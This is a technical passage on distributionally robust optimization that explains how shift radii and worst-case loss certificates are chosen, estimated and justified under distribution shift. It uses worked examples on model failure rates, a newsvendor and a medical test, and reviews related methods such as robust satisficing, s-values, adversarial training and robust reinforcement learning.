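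It would be hard to get a number from this theorem, because it gives r_n only up to a constant and the critical radius depends on P_S. It also requires losses with smooth derivatives, so it does not apply to a failure rate. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) drops the restrictive assumptions on the losses and on the cost of moving mass, and does not limit the radius to a special range.

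Fixed radii are also the natural choice against an attacker who alters a model's inputs, because collecting more data does not reduce how far the attacker can change them. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove for this setting that the lowest certificate around P_n converges to the lowest certificate around P_S. Their results extend to a ball that combines the two families of distance, in which the adversary first reweights cases and then moves them. A company could use such a ball if it expects both a new mix of requests and some requests unlike any in its test.

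### Divergences that do not add up

The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences do not obey the triangle inequality. If the share of hard requests rises from 5% to 15% and then to 25%, with nothing else changing, the divergence between the first and last distributions is larger than the sum of the divergences for the two steps.

| Change in the share of hard requests | Chi-square divergence | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
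|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.211 | 0.070 |
| 15% to 25% | 0.078 | 0.034 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.289 | 0.104 |
| 5% to 25% directly | 0.842 | 0.225 |

A ball around the first distribution with the summed radius would not contain the last one. The distance between the two can be infinite. If one request in 10,000 is of some rare kind, a test of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. When it contains none, any P_T that includes this kind is infinitely far from P_n, however close P_T is to P_S.

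A divergence that obeys the inequality would not necessarily help. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1, obeys it. But *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) points out that every continuous distribution is at distance 1 from P_n, so a ball around P_n with a radius below 1 contains no continuous distributions. The paper instead takes the worst case around P_S and estimates it from the sample.

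The same approach works for the other divergences. If P_T is within Δ of P_S, its expected loss is at most the worst expected loss over the ball of radius Δ around P_S. The analyst cannot compute that worst case, but can compute the one over the ball of the same radius around P_n and bound the difference. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, contrast this with the small balls of empirical likelihood. The procedure is the same, but the radius stays fixed instead of shrinking in proportion to 1/n.

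For a failure rate, the estimation is easy. If the model fails with probability p under P_S, the highest failure rate within a chi-square radius of Δ is

p + √(Δ p(1 − p)),

as long as this is at most 100%. The expression increases with p when p is below one half, so inserting a 95% upper bound for p gives a 95% upper bound for the worst case.

### The cost of estimating a worst case

Other losses are harder because the worst case depends on the upper tail of the loss, where data are scarce. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences in which f(t) grows like t^k for large ratios t, with k above 1. A smaller k puts a smaller penalty on multiplying the weight of a rare case, so the ball is larger. For losses between 0 and M, they prove that the error in the estimated worst case is of order n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithms, where k* = k/(k − 1). The chi-square divergence has k = k*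 = 2, so its rate is n^(−1/2). With k = 1.5, the rate slows to n^(−1/3), and it slows further as k approaches 1.

They also prove that no method can improve these rates across all distributions by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a loss that is almost always 0 but occasionally M. The table shows what happens to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests under a chi-square radius of 0.2105 or its equivalent on the common scale for small changes.

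| Divergence | Error rate | Highest failure rate in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (k = 2) | n^(−1/2) | 0.47% |
| k = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 0.95% |
| Kullback-Leibler (the limit k = 1) | outside the theorem | 2.35% |

A test of 10,000 requests misses this failure 37% of the time, and the estimated worst case is then zero. This underestimate is five times as large with the Kullback-Leibler ball as with the chi-square ball.

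The constants are large as well. For the chi-square radius of 0.2105, 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, the theorem limits the error to 691 percentage points, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. Lowering the limit to one point would take about 10 billion requests. The direct formula is far better for this loss. The slow rates also describe the hardest distributions. For a given distribution and a sufficiently smooth problem, Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust decision converges at the usual n^(−1/2) rate and is approximately normal in large samples.

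### The price in the running example

Suppose the company somehow knows that the chi-square divergence from P_S to P_T will be at most 0.2105, the exact size of the coming shift. Taking the observed failure rate of 2% as the true one, the certificate is

2% + √(0.2105 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2% + 6.42% = 8.42%.

The actual rate in deployment is 4%. Replacing 2% with its 95% upper bound of 2.23% raises the certificate to 9.0%, so sampling error accounts for only about 0.6 points of it. The table repeats the calculation for other changes in the mix, with the radius always set to the true divergence.

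| Share of hard requests in deployment | Radius | Actual failure rate | Certificate | Certificate with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 3% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| 15% | 0.2105 | 4% | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 1.32 | 7% | 18.1% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 4.26 | 11% | 30.9% | 32.7% |

In every row, the actual rise in the failure rate is 31% of the rise that the certificate allows for (before sampling error). The certificate allows for more because the worst-case distribution uses the whole radius to make failures more likely. In the 15% row, it makes every failure 4.2 times as likely, whether the request is hard or easy. The real shift triples the weight of all hard requests, including the 79% that the model handles correctly.

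A radius of 0.0204 would have been enough for this loss, since

2% + √(0.0204 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4%.

The radius of 0.0204 is less than a tenth of the true divergence, so P_T lies far outside the smaller ball. The bound still holds, just as a small f-divergence ball can bound the loss under P_S without containing P_S. But 0.0204 is the divergence between a 2% failure rate and a 4% one, so to choose it in advance, the company would have to know the failure rate in deployment, which is what the certificate is meant to bound.

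Knowing what kind of change to expect helps more. If only the mix of hard and easy requests can change, the company can restrict the ball to such changes, and the same radius of 0.2105 gives exactly 4%. Limiting how much more likely any request can become also helps. Duchi and Namkoong describe a ball containing every distribution that could be a subpopulation making up at least a given share of P_S. With a share of one third, no request can become more than three times as likely. This ball contains the real shift, and its certificate is 3 × 2% = 6%.

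### What the radius does to the decision

A certificate bounds the loss of whatever decision the analyst makes. It does not show that DRO made a better decision than ERM would have. Li and colleagues address that question with their bound on the excess loss in deployment, which uses the order-1 Wasserstein distance. J_S and J_T are again the lowest achievable expected losses under P_S and P_T. In full, the bound for DRO states that, with high probability, the excess loss is at most

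L × (distance from P_T to the ball of radius r around P_S) + robustness penalty + (J_S − J_T) + statistical error.

The bound is easiest to derive with unlimited data, when P_n equals P_S. The loss of the DRO decision under P_T is at most its worst-case loss over the ball plus L times the distance from P_T to the ball. DRO minimizes the worst-case loss, so its decision's worst-case loss is no higher than that of x_S, the best decision under P_S. The worst-case loss of x_S is J_S plus the robustness penalty. Subtracting J_T gives the first three terms of the bound.

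The first term falls to zero once the radius reaches W(P_S, P_T), while the penalty grows with the radius. The third term, the environment gap, does not depend on the method. It is positive when deployment is the easier environment, because we compare the decision with J_S in the argument, while excess loss is measured from J_T. The statistical error is of order 1/√n in any dimension, but its constant depends on the diameter of the region and the complexity of the set of decisions.

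When the radius equals the true shift, the DRO bound has the penalty instead of the ERM bound's L × Δ term. The DRO bound can therefore be much lower if x_S is less sensitive than other decisions.

### Comparing upper bounds

The example with loss |1 − xz|, in which ERM and DRO both choose x = 1 at every radius below 1, shows how little this may mean. Suppose that z, which was always 1 in training, always equals some number a in deployment. Li and colleagues calculate that the excess loss is |a − 1| plus the environment gap, which is exactly their bound for ERM. Their bound for DRO is

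max(|a − 1|, r) + the environment gap,

because the uncovered shift is |a − 1| − r (or zero if the ball covers it) and the penalty is r.

| Deployment value a | Excess loss of both methods | ERM bound | DRO bound, r = 0.2 | DRO bound, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The DRO bound is never below the ERM bound. Here x = 1 is the most sensitive decision, so the penalty cancels the ball's entire benefit. The two bounds also differ in most rows of the last column, even though the decisions are identical, so we can't use the order of the bounds to tell which decision is better.

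The same problem arises when the DRO bound is lower. With an unlimited sample, ERM chooses x_S. If the radius equals the true shift, P_T is inside the ball, so the loss of x_S under P_T is at most its worst-case loss over the ball, which is J_S plus the penalty. ERM's excess loss is therefore at most the penalty plus J_S − J_T, which is exactly the DRO bound. The ERM bound is higher because it uses the slope of the most sensitive decision instead of the slope of x_S.

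Robust satisficing, a rival method, also calls for caution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) began its statistical theory. The analyst sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method looks for the decision whose expected loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. In the example, accepting a training loss of 1/3 leads to x = 2/3. This decision loses nothing at a = 1.5 and 0.67 at a = 0.5, while x = 1 loses 0.5 at both. The 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues favours DRO when the analyst knows the size of a shift but not its direction. It can favour robust satisficing when the analyst knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. The theoretical part of that comparison again compares two upper bounds.

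Apart from statistical error, DRO guarantees the lowest worst-case loss over the ball. Duchi and Namkoong note that this does not by itself ensure better performance than ERM when the shift is not the worst one. In an example from Lee and Raginsky, training outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1. One option always has a loss of 1. The other has a loss of 0 if the outcome is below 1, and otherwise a loss set here to 10. ERM picks the second option because its loss in training is always 0. With a radius of 0.01, an adversary can push the top 14% of outcomes up to 1, which raises the second option's expected loss to 1.41, so DRO picks the first. If that shift occurs, DRO's expected loss is 0.41 lower than ERM's. If every outcome instead rises by 0.01, a shift of the same size, ERM's expected loss is only 0.1, a tenth of DRO's.

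## What can justify a shift radius

A conditional certificate needs a value for Δ, the limit on the distance between P_S and P_T, and the training sample cannot provide one. Two worlds can have the same training distribution but differ after release. In the first, nothing changes, so P_T equals P_S. In the second, users send only requests on which the model fails. The company draws its 10,000 test requests before release, so they have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any radius or certificate computed from them.

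Suppose a rule produces a certificate that holds in deployment with 95% probability, whatever P_T is. The failure rate in the second world is 100%, so the certificate must be 100% for at least 95% of samples. It must then be 100% just as often in the first world, where the true rate is about 2%. This holds for every n, so a larger test doesn't help. To get a lower certificate, the company has to rule out some deployment distributions in advance, and its reasons for doing so must come from outside the sample.

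Research on domain adaptation, which means learning from one distribution for use on another, reached a similar conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions about the two distributions allow adaptation to succeed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates several such theorems, which show that some plausible assumptions are too weak. Even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed and the two input distributions are close in a standard sense, a learner's error can exceed one half with high probability.

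### Past shifts between sites or periods

The most direct outside evidence for a shift radius is a record of earlier changes. An analyst with data from many seasons can measure the distance between each season and the next, then set Δ to the largest distance on record. We can calculate the probability that Δ covers the next change if that change is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so that it is equally likely to hold any rank by size. The newest of 20 changes is then the largest with probability 1/20, so the largest of 19 recorded changes covers the next one with 95% probability. With four recorded changes, the probability is 80%.

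Suppose the newsvendor's largest recorded change is 3 copies. Adding a sampling radius of 1 copy gives a total radius of 4, and the certificate for an order of 15 copies is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 copies. If the sampling radius and the shift limit each hold with 95% probability, the certificate holds with at least 90% probability. The shift limit has a probability here only because of the exchangeability assumption.

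That assumption can easily fail. Changes may grow from year to year, or the next one may have a new cause. Nineteen quiet seasons are a poor guide to the season in which a rival newspaper closes, and a company releasing its first product has no past changes to measure. Past changes are also hard to measure accurately. Two samples from the same distribution will differ by some distance, and in high dimensions that distance can be larger than the shift. The recorded changes may therefore be mostly sampling noise, which tends to make the radius too large.

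In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested a radius based on known shifts. They built prediction intervals for nine regression datasets, aiming for 95% coverage, and simulated shifts of different strengths by reweighting the test inputs. They set the radius at 0.01, roughly the median chi-square divergence of those shifts. On five datasets, their intervals' average coverage was consistently above 95%, while that of standard intervals fell below it. The shifts on the other four were larger than the radius was meant for. However, they chose the radius using the same simulated shifts they tested it on, and that information isn't available before a real deployment.

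One can also use a record of shifts to predict performance directly, by fitting a line that relates a model's accuracy to the distance between distributions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, warn that this relation can vary substantially with the kind of shift, so two shifts of the same size can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. They demonstrate a failure of this approach on a real shift.

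### Unlabelled deployment data

A company sees what users ask long before anyone checks the answers. In the running example, the company would soon see from its request logs that 15% of requests are hard. It could use the divergence between the old and new request mixes as a radius, which gives the earlier certificate of 9.0%.

The company can do better by reweighting the test results. If the failure rate for each kind of request has not changed, this gives the true rate of 4%. The 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, half the certificate, because reweighting uses the direction of the shift as well as its size.

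But suppose that the hard requests have become harder in ways the logs don't record, and the model now fails on 41% of them. The failure rate is then 0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 1% = 7%, and the logs look exactly the same. Unlabelled data reveal a change in the inputs but not a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even an analyst who knows P_S and the deployment inputs completely can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if further assumptions fix the relation between inputs and outcomes in deployment. Two common assumptions that do so are covariate shift, where the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same, and label shift, where the probability of each input given the outcome stays the same.

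A medical example, modelled on theirs, shows how much the choice matters. Half of the patients in the training data are ill. A test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier predicts illness whenever the test is positive, so its error rate is 20%. In deployment, the share of positive tests rises from 60% to 78%.

- Under label shift, the illness has become more common. A positive share of 78% means that 80% of patients are ill, and the error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.
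- Under covariate shift, a positive result still means a 75% chance of illness and a negative one a 12.5% chance. The error rate is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or about 22%.

The classifier has become either better or worse, and the unlabelled records fit both possibilities equally well. No number of test results can settle which is right, but a doctor may know from medical knowledge, for instance that the illness causes the test result and the biology has not changed.

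Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the model's validation error rate, then predict that the deployment error rate will equal the share of deployment cases below the same threshold. On their benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It is an estimate rather than a bound, and they point out that it must fail for some shifts. For example, it would fail if the model became less accurate but stayed just as confident.

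Checking a sample of deployment answers is often more useful than any of these ways to justify a radius. If reviewers label 400 random deployment requests and find 16 failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.6%, with no assumption about how the new requests relate to the old ones. The bound applies only to the period in which those requests arrived, so a later change would require new labels.

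### A smallest protected group

A different justification starts from the people or cases that the certificate should protect. Suppose that the analyst wants it to hold for every group that makes up at least a share α of P_S. Let G be such a group, with share a ≥ α. Within the group, an event A has probability

P_S(A and G)/a ≤ P_S(A)/a ≤ P_S(A)/α.

So no event is more than 1/α times as likely in the group as in the whole population. The converse also holds. If a distribution Q never exceeds P_S by more than this factor, then P_S − αQ is nowhere negative, and we can write

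P_S = αQ + (1 − α)R

for some distribution R. Q therefore describes a group of share α, although membership may depend partly on chance. The limit of 1/α on the probability ratio fixes the ambiguity set, with no distance left to choose. The set also contains every mixture of such groups.

The worst expected loss over this set is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. For a failure rate p, it is p/α, capped at 100%. If the company protects every group that makes up 5% of the test, its certificate is 20 × 2% = 40%. The worst such group contains all 200 failures and 300 successes. The model fails on only 21% of the hard requests, which also make up 5% of the test, but the certificate is higher because the guarantee has to cover groups that nobody has named.

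A chi-square ball would also cover these shifts, but with a looser certificate. The divergence is the average squared ratio minus 1. Ratios that average 1 and never exceed 1/α have an average square of at most 1/α, so the ball needs a radius of 1/α − 1. For α = 5%, the radius is 19 and the certificate is 63%.

Choosing α is a policy decision about whom to protect, which a hospital or regulator can debate. The chosen α supports a claim about deployment only if P_T is a mixture of groups that each make up at least a fraction α of the test distribution. The 6% certificate from the previous section, with α = 1/3, covers the company's change of mix, but it fails if the hard requests also become harder and the failure rate reaches 7%. A certificate with α = 5% could also fail if an industry's share of requests rises from 1% in testing to 30% after release, because that is a 30-fold increase and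 α = 5% allows at most a 20-fold one. If deployment brings a new kind of request, P_T is outside the set for every α.

### Estimating the shift from variation within the data

Cauchois and colleagues use groups within the data to estimate a radius. They work with prediction sets, which should contain the true answer with, say, 95% probability. A model gives every possible answer a score that is higher when the answer fits worse, and the prediction set contains all answers with scores up to a threshold. One version of their procedure has four steps:

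1. Choose a smallest share δ, such as one third of the validation data, and draw random directions in the space of inputs.
2. Along each direction, find the slab of inputs, containing at least a share δ of the cases, in which the prediction sets miss the true answer most often.
3. Raise the threshold until coverage reaches 95% even in the worst slab, for most of the directions.
4. Convert the threshold into a radius, by finding the largest divergence ball over which it still guarantees 95% coverage.

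The last step uses the same formula as the certificate for a failure rate. Suppose that the threshold from step 3 leaves out 0.83% of the validation scores. Since

0.83% + √(0.2105 × 0.0083 × 0.9917) ≈ 5%,

this threshold corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.2105.

Cauchois and colleagues assume that future data may shift by as much as the existing data vary from region to region. They describe their method as well motivated "but still heuristic". The argument from two worlds still applies, because the method computes the radius from the validation data and so gives the same radius in both worlds. Their coverage theorem therefore still assumes that the true divergence is no larger than the radius.

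Cauchois and colleagues also tested the method on real shifts, using new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition datasets. Other researchers had collected these images by carefully following the original procedures. Standard prediction sets covered the true label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage under all three ways of estimating the shift that Cauchois and colleagues tried, and were not much larger.

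This is encouraging for moderate shifts, but the new images came from an attempt to repeat the old collection process. A deployment with a new type of camera, or a new relation between images and labels, may differ from the validation data far more than any slab of those data differs from the rest.

### What recent methods calibrate

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 "calibrate" a radius or an ambiguity set, but they use the word for quite different procedures. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) corrects a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes, such as power outages, from the circumstances. For each held-out case, the method computes the probability that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the observed one. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 30%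 of outcomes land in the model's top tenth, the model has put too little probability there, and the method moves the whole ambiguity set to compensate. The radius then has to cover the error that remains.

Their theory assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one distribution. If those cases come from deployment, the method can correct a shift that has already happened, but it does not account for later shifts. The table compares the method with other recent work.

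| Work | What determines the radius | Use of deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Errors on held-out cases | Only if the held-out cases come from deployment |
| Guo, fixed conformal radius | Simulated problems with known distributions | None |
| Ehyaei and colleagues, main finite-sample theorem | Sample size, confidence level and complexity of the classifier | None |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | A shift size or direction that the analyst supplies | None required |
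| *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* | A limit on the shift that the analyst supplies | None |

The last two methods are useful to an analyst who already has information about the shift. They work out what follows from that information but do not produce it.

### Widening the radius after errors

Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can let mistakes set the radius. Suppose the newsvendor announces a limit each morning that demand should exceed on no more than 5% of days. The limit is last season's threshold plus a radius r, which starts at zero. After a miss, r rises by 0.95 copies, and after any other day it falls by 0.05. If there are m misses in T days, the total change in r is

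0.95m − 0.05(T − m) = m − 0.05T.

Suppose demand never exceeds the old threshold by more than 20 copies. Once r reaches 20, no miss is possible, so r never exceeds 20.95. The number of misses m over T days is therefore at most 0.05T + 20.95. Over 1,000 days there are at most 70 misses, or 7% of days, and the excess over 5% shrinks towards zero as T grows. The calculation assumes nothing about how demand changes from day to day, so it holds even if the future is unlike the past.

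The guarantee is weak just after a sudden shift, when the harm is greatest. If demand jumps by 20 copies, the first 22 days can all be misses. In Guo's simulation, an adaptive radius needed 123 observations to recover from an abrupt change. The method suits a newsvendor, who learns of each mistake the same evening and can absorb the loss, but not a system where one failure is a disaster or where failures take years to discover. It also cannot justify a certificate before release.

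### Reporting the smallest harmful shift

An analyst can name an unacceptable loss and compute the smallest shift that would cause it, instead of assuming a shift and computing the loss. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system at a threshold y as the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from P_S at which the expected loss reaches y. They argue that people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible divergence. They compare their approach with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which the link was convincing partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden cause could have explained it away.

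If R is the loss of a random case under P_S, the stability is

max over λ of { λy − log E[e^(λR)] }.

The search is over a single number, and the most harmful shift of that size reweights each case in proportion to e^(λR). For the company's model, the smallest shift that raises the failure rate from 2% to 5% has a divergence of

0.05 × log(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.98) = 0.016.

The real change of mix has a divergence of 0.070, more than four times the stability of 0.016, yet it raises the failure rate only to 4%. The stability guarantees that no smaller shift can cause the damage, but many larger shifts are harmless.

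The number is more informative if the company considers only changes in the mix of requests. Hard requests must then reach 20% of the total to push the failure rate to 5%, a divergence of 0.140. The claim therefore fails if the share of hard requests quadruples, and someone who knows the customers can judge how plausible that is.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) applies the same idea to scientific findings. The s-value is e^(−D), where D is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence at which an estimated effect falls to zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the sign of the effect. For a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is e^(−μ²/(2σ²)). If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation and n = 10,000, the sample mean is typically about ten standard errors from zero, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation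 for the nonzero sample mean. But the s-value is 0.995, and more data from the same distribution would not lower it.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler studied a job-training experiment with 722 participants, in which the estimated average effect on yearly earnings was $820. They found that changing only the distribution of age, of education or of earlier earnings could reverse the sign of this effect. They also estimated an effect of $1,637 for a subset of participants that earlier researchers had used and −$848 for the rest. Each estimate has a standard error of more than $650, so sampling error accounts for part of the difference, but the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error.

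An s-value can also help an analyst decide what to measure. Gupta and Rothenhäusler collected only the target group's averages for the three most sensitive variables, then reweighted the training data as little as possible to match them. The resulting estimates were closer to the target group's effect than the unadjusted ones. The method required the training data to include some members of the target group.

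Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on later years of a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether low-income people had recently visited a doctor. To calculate stability, they allowed only ten core variables to shift and set the threshold at an error rate of 44%.

| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability | Performance in later years, up to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
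| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 | Much worse |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Stable |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Stable |

The measure identified the fragile model, which relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, a variable whose distribution later changed. The sizes of the differences in stability were less informative, because the random forest's stability was close to LightGBM's but it held up about as well as logistic regression. This evidence comes from one dataset and three models, and the variables the analysts chose turned out to include the important one.

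The reverse approach still requires deciding, at a later step, how large a shift is plausible. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, based on their experience, treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, and say that the threshold should generally depend on the shift one expects. Since −log 0.6 = 0.51, their rule amounts to a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.51.

Both measures also ignore cases with no probability under P_S, and in practice they reweight only observed cases. They can therefore rate a fragile estimate as stable. In the fourth dataset of Anscombe's quartet, ten points share one value of x and a single distant point determines the slope. No reweighting can make that slope negative, so its s-value is 0, the most stable score possible, even though one new observation could make the slope negative.

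Distant thresholds are hard to assess even without that problem. Namkoong and colleagues show that, for losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, the error in the estimated stability shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the threshold is less than twice that distribution's mean. When the threshold is k times the mean, with k above 2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/k), up to logarithmic factors, and no estimator can achieve a faster rate across such distributions.

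### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, which needs an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius, looks for the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

expected loss under P ≤ τ + k × W(P, P_n).

The number k, called fragility, limits how fast the loss can grow with distance. To check a decision for a given k, we move each data point to where the loss minus k times the distance moved is greatest. The decision passes if the average of these greatest values is at most the target loss τ. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that the smallest k for which some decision passes is never above L, the steepest slope of any decision's loss. The target τ must be at least the lowest average loss on the data, and a common suggestion is to set it a chosen percentage higher.

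In the earlier example with loss |1 − xz|, setting τ = 1/3 gave x = 2/3, whose loss changes with slope 2/3. If deployment is a distance s away, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 1/3 + 2s/3 for this choice and at most s for ERM's choice, x = 1. Satisficing has the lower bound only if s is greater than 1, so deciding whether to accept its higher training loss requires some idea of how large the shift will be.

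Turning the inequality into a number for deployment requires the same information, because the inequality contains W(P_T, P_n). According to Li and colleagues (2026), Wang and others showed in 2025 that, for certain convex problems, τ and a Wasserstein radius can be chosen so that this method and DRO select the same decision. An analyst who sets τ at 10% above the lowest training loss may therefore be choosing a radius without knowing its size. The method's inequality still holds at every distance, whereas a DRO certificate needs a separate argument about the loss's slope once P_T is outside the ball. Both guarantees can fail for a failure rate, because its loss may have no finite slope.

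Li and colleagues compared the methods on a problem in which planners stock several locations before demand is known, then move goods or place emergency orders. The planners know that demand will rise but may misjudge by how much. When early orders were cheap and the planners greatly underestimated the rise, satisficing had lower total costs than DRO. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and DRO eventually did better when the planners had overestimated the rise.

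## Tuned radii and tests under real shifts

In applied work, analysts often set the radius without either derivation. They train the model at several radii and keep the radius that performs best on held-out data. The source of that data determines what the radius protects against.

### Choosing on training data or on deployment data

Analysts usually choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four of them at each candidate radius, and measure the loss on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then pick the radius with the lowest average loss. All the data come from P_S, so they are choosing the radius for performance without shift. In the large-sample problems of Lam's impossibility theorem, robustness can't improve on ERM, so cross-validation can't find a radius that does.

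DRO can improve results when there is less data. Samples tend to underestimate very high quantiles, and Zhang and colleagues show that for distances of order above 1, DRO corrects the intercept of a quantile regression in the right direction. At small radii it therefore beats an ordinary penalized regression with the same slopes. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, compared ERM and DRO on traffic routing and on a network design problem. On new test data, ERM's decisions had higher losses than in training, while the robust decisions had lower losses than their certificates. They describe this as the pattern Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found in problems without constraints of this kind. Neither result involves a change between training and deployment.

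Suppose the company in the running example can still choose between two models. Model A, the one it tested, fails on 21% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones. Model B fails on 10% of hard requests and 2% of easy ones.

| Requests used for the comparison | Share of hard requests | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 5% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Deployment data | 15% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

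If the two models come from two different radii, cross-validation picks the radius that gives A, and a larger training set only makes that choice more certain. B does better on deployment data, but the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, so the company needs many labelled requests to detect it. If the models rarely fail on the same request, the company would pick B about 72% of the time with 400 labelled deployment requests and about 98% of the time with 5,000.

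Tuning on deployment data is sensible when the data are available, but it cannot support a certificate that the company issues before release. The labels may also arrive late. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary that argues for DRO, describes a large US online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The commentary reports that the true outcomes could be observed only a few months later, and that by then the model had become much worse for customers who joined after a marketing campaign. Nobody could have tuned a radius on those customers in time for the decisions about them.

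A tuned radius is also a poor estimate of the size of the shift, even with plenty of deployment data. The newsvendor with unrestricted demand orders the same quantity at every order-1 radius, so the loss on any data set is the same for every radius. But for an order of 15 copies, the certificate is 2.6 copies at a radius of 0.1 and 12.5 copies at a radius of 10. Because tuning compares radii by the decisions they produce, it can't determine which certificate to believe here.

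### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an adversary has altered to raise its loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connected it to Wasserstein DRO. They replace the limit on distance with a price. The adversary may move each training case z_i anywhere, but pays γ times the cost c(z, z_i) of the move, typically the squared distance. Training then minimizes

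(1/n) Σ max over z of { ℓ(x, z) − γ c(z, z_i) }.

For each case, the computer approximately solves a small maximization by changing the input in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the maximization is concave and this search finds the true maximum. But a large γ keeps the changed inputs close to the data, so the method has guarantees only for moderate levels of robustness.

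The certificate takes two lines to derive. When mass moves from z_i to z, the new loss ℓ(z) equals [ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z_i)] + γ c(z, z_i), and the bracket is at most the maximum above. Averaging over all the mass shows that, for every distribution Q whose average moving cost from the data is ρ,

expected loss under Q ≤ γρ + average of the maxima.

This holds for every ρ at once, so the analyst can train without choosing a radius. Take the newsvendor who orders 15 copies, with a penalty of γ = 0.25 times the squared distance that demand is moved. On a busy day, moving demand from 20 to 22 raises the shortfall from 5 to 7 copies and incurs a penalty of 0.25 × 4 = 1, which leaves 6. No other move has a larger net gain. On a quiet day, no move adds more to the shortfall than its penalty. The average of the maxima is 0.5 × 6 = 3 copies, and the average squared distance moved is 0.5 × 4 = 2. At ρ =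 2 the bound is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 copies, which the moved distribution attains. At ρ = 8 the bound is 5 copies, although the true worst case is 4.5.

The user picks γ without basing it on a sampling calculation or an estimate of any shift, and training then determines the radius at which the certificate is exact. To account for sampling error, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical term of order 1/√n, which extends the bound to distances from P_S.

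Someone defending a system against an attacker may have good reason to choose a particular ρ, for example because a human would notice larger changes to an image. This choice rests on an assumption about what the attacker can do, so the resulting shift radius is conditional in the usual way. It covers only changes that the cost allows. In classification, the method assigns an infinite cost to changing a label, so the ball excludes changes in class proportions, as it did in the fairness audits. A model defended against altered images can therefore remain just as vulnerable to a new mix of images.

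### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, which is a rule for acting in each state of its environment, from the rewards that follow its actions. Robust versions put a ball around the estimated probabilities of the next state and assume the worst distribution in it:

value of a state = best over actions of [ reward + discount × worst expected value of the next state ].

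Researchers use this equation for two problems. When the program learns from a fixed log, some actions appear only a few times in some states, and the ball allows for the error in those estimates. Its radius should shrink as the number of recorded visits grows. When the program learns in a simulator and then acts in the real world, the ball allows for errors in the simulator. More simulation cannot reduce those errors.

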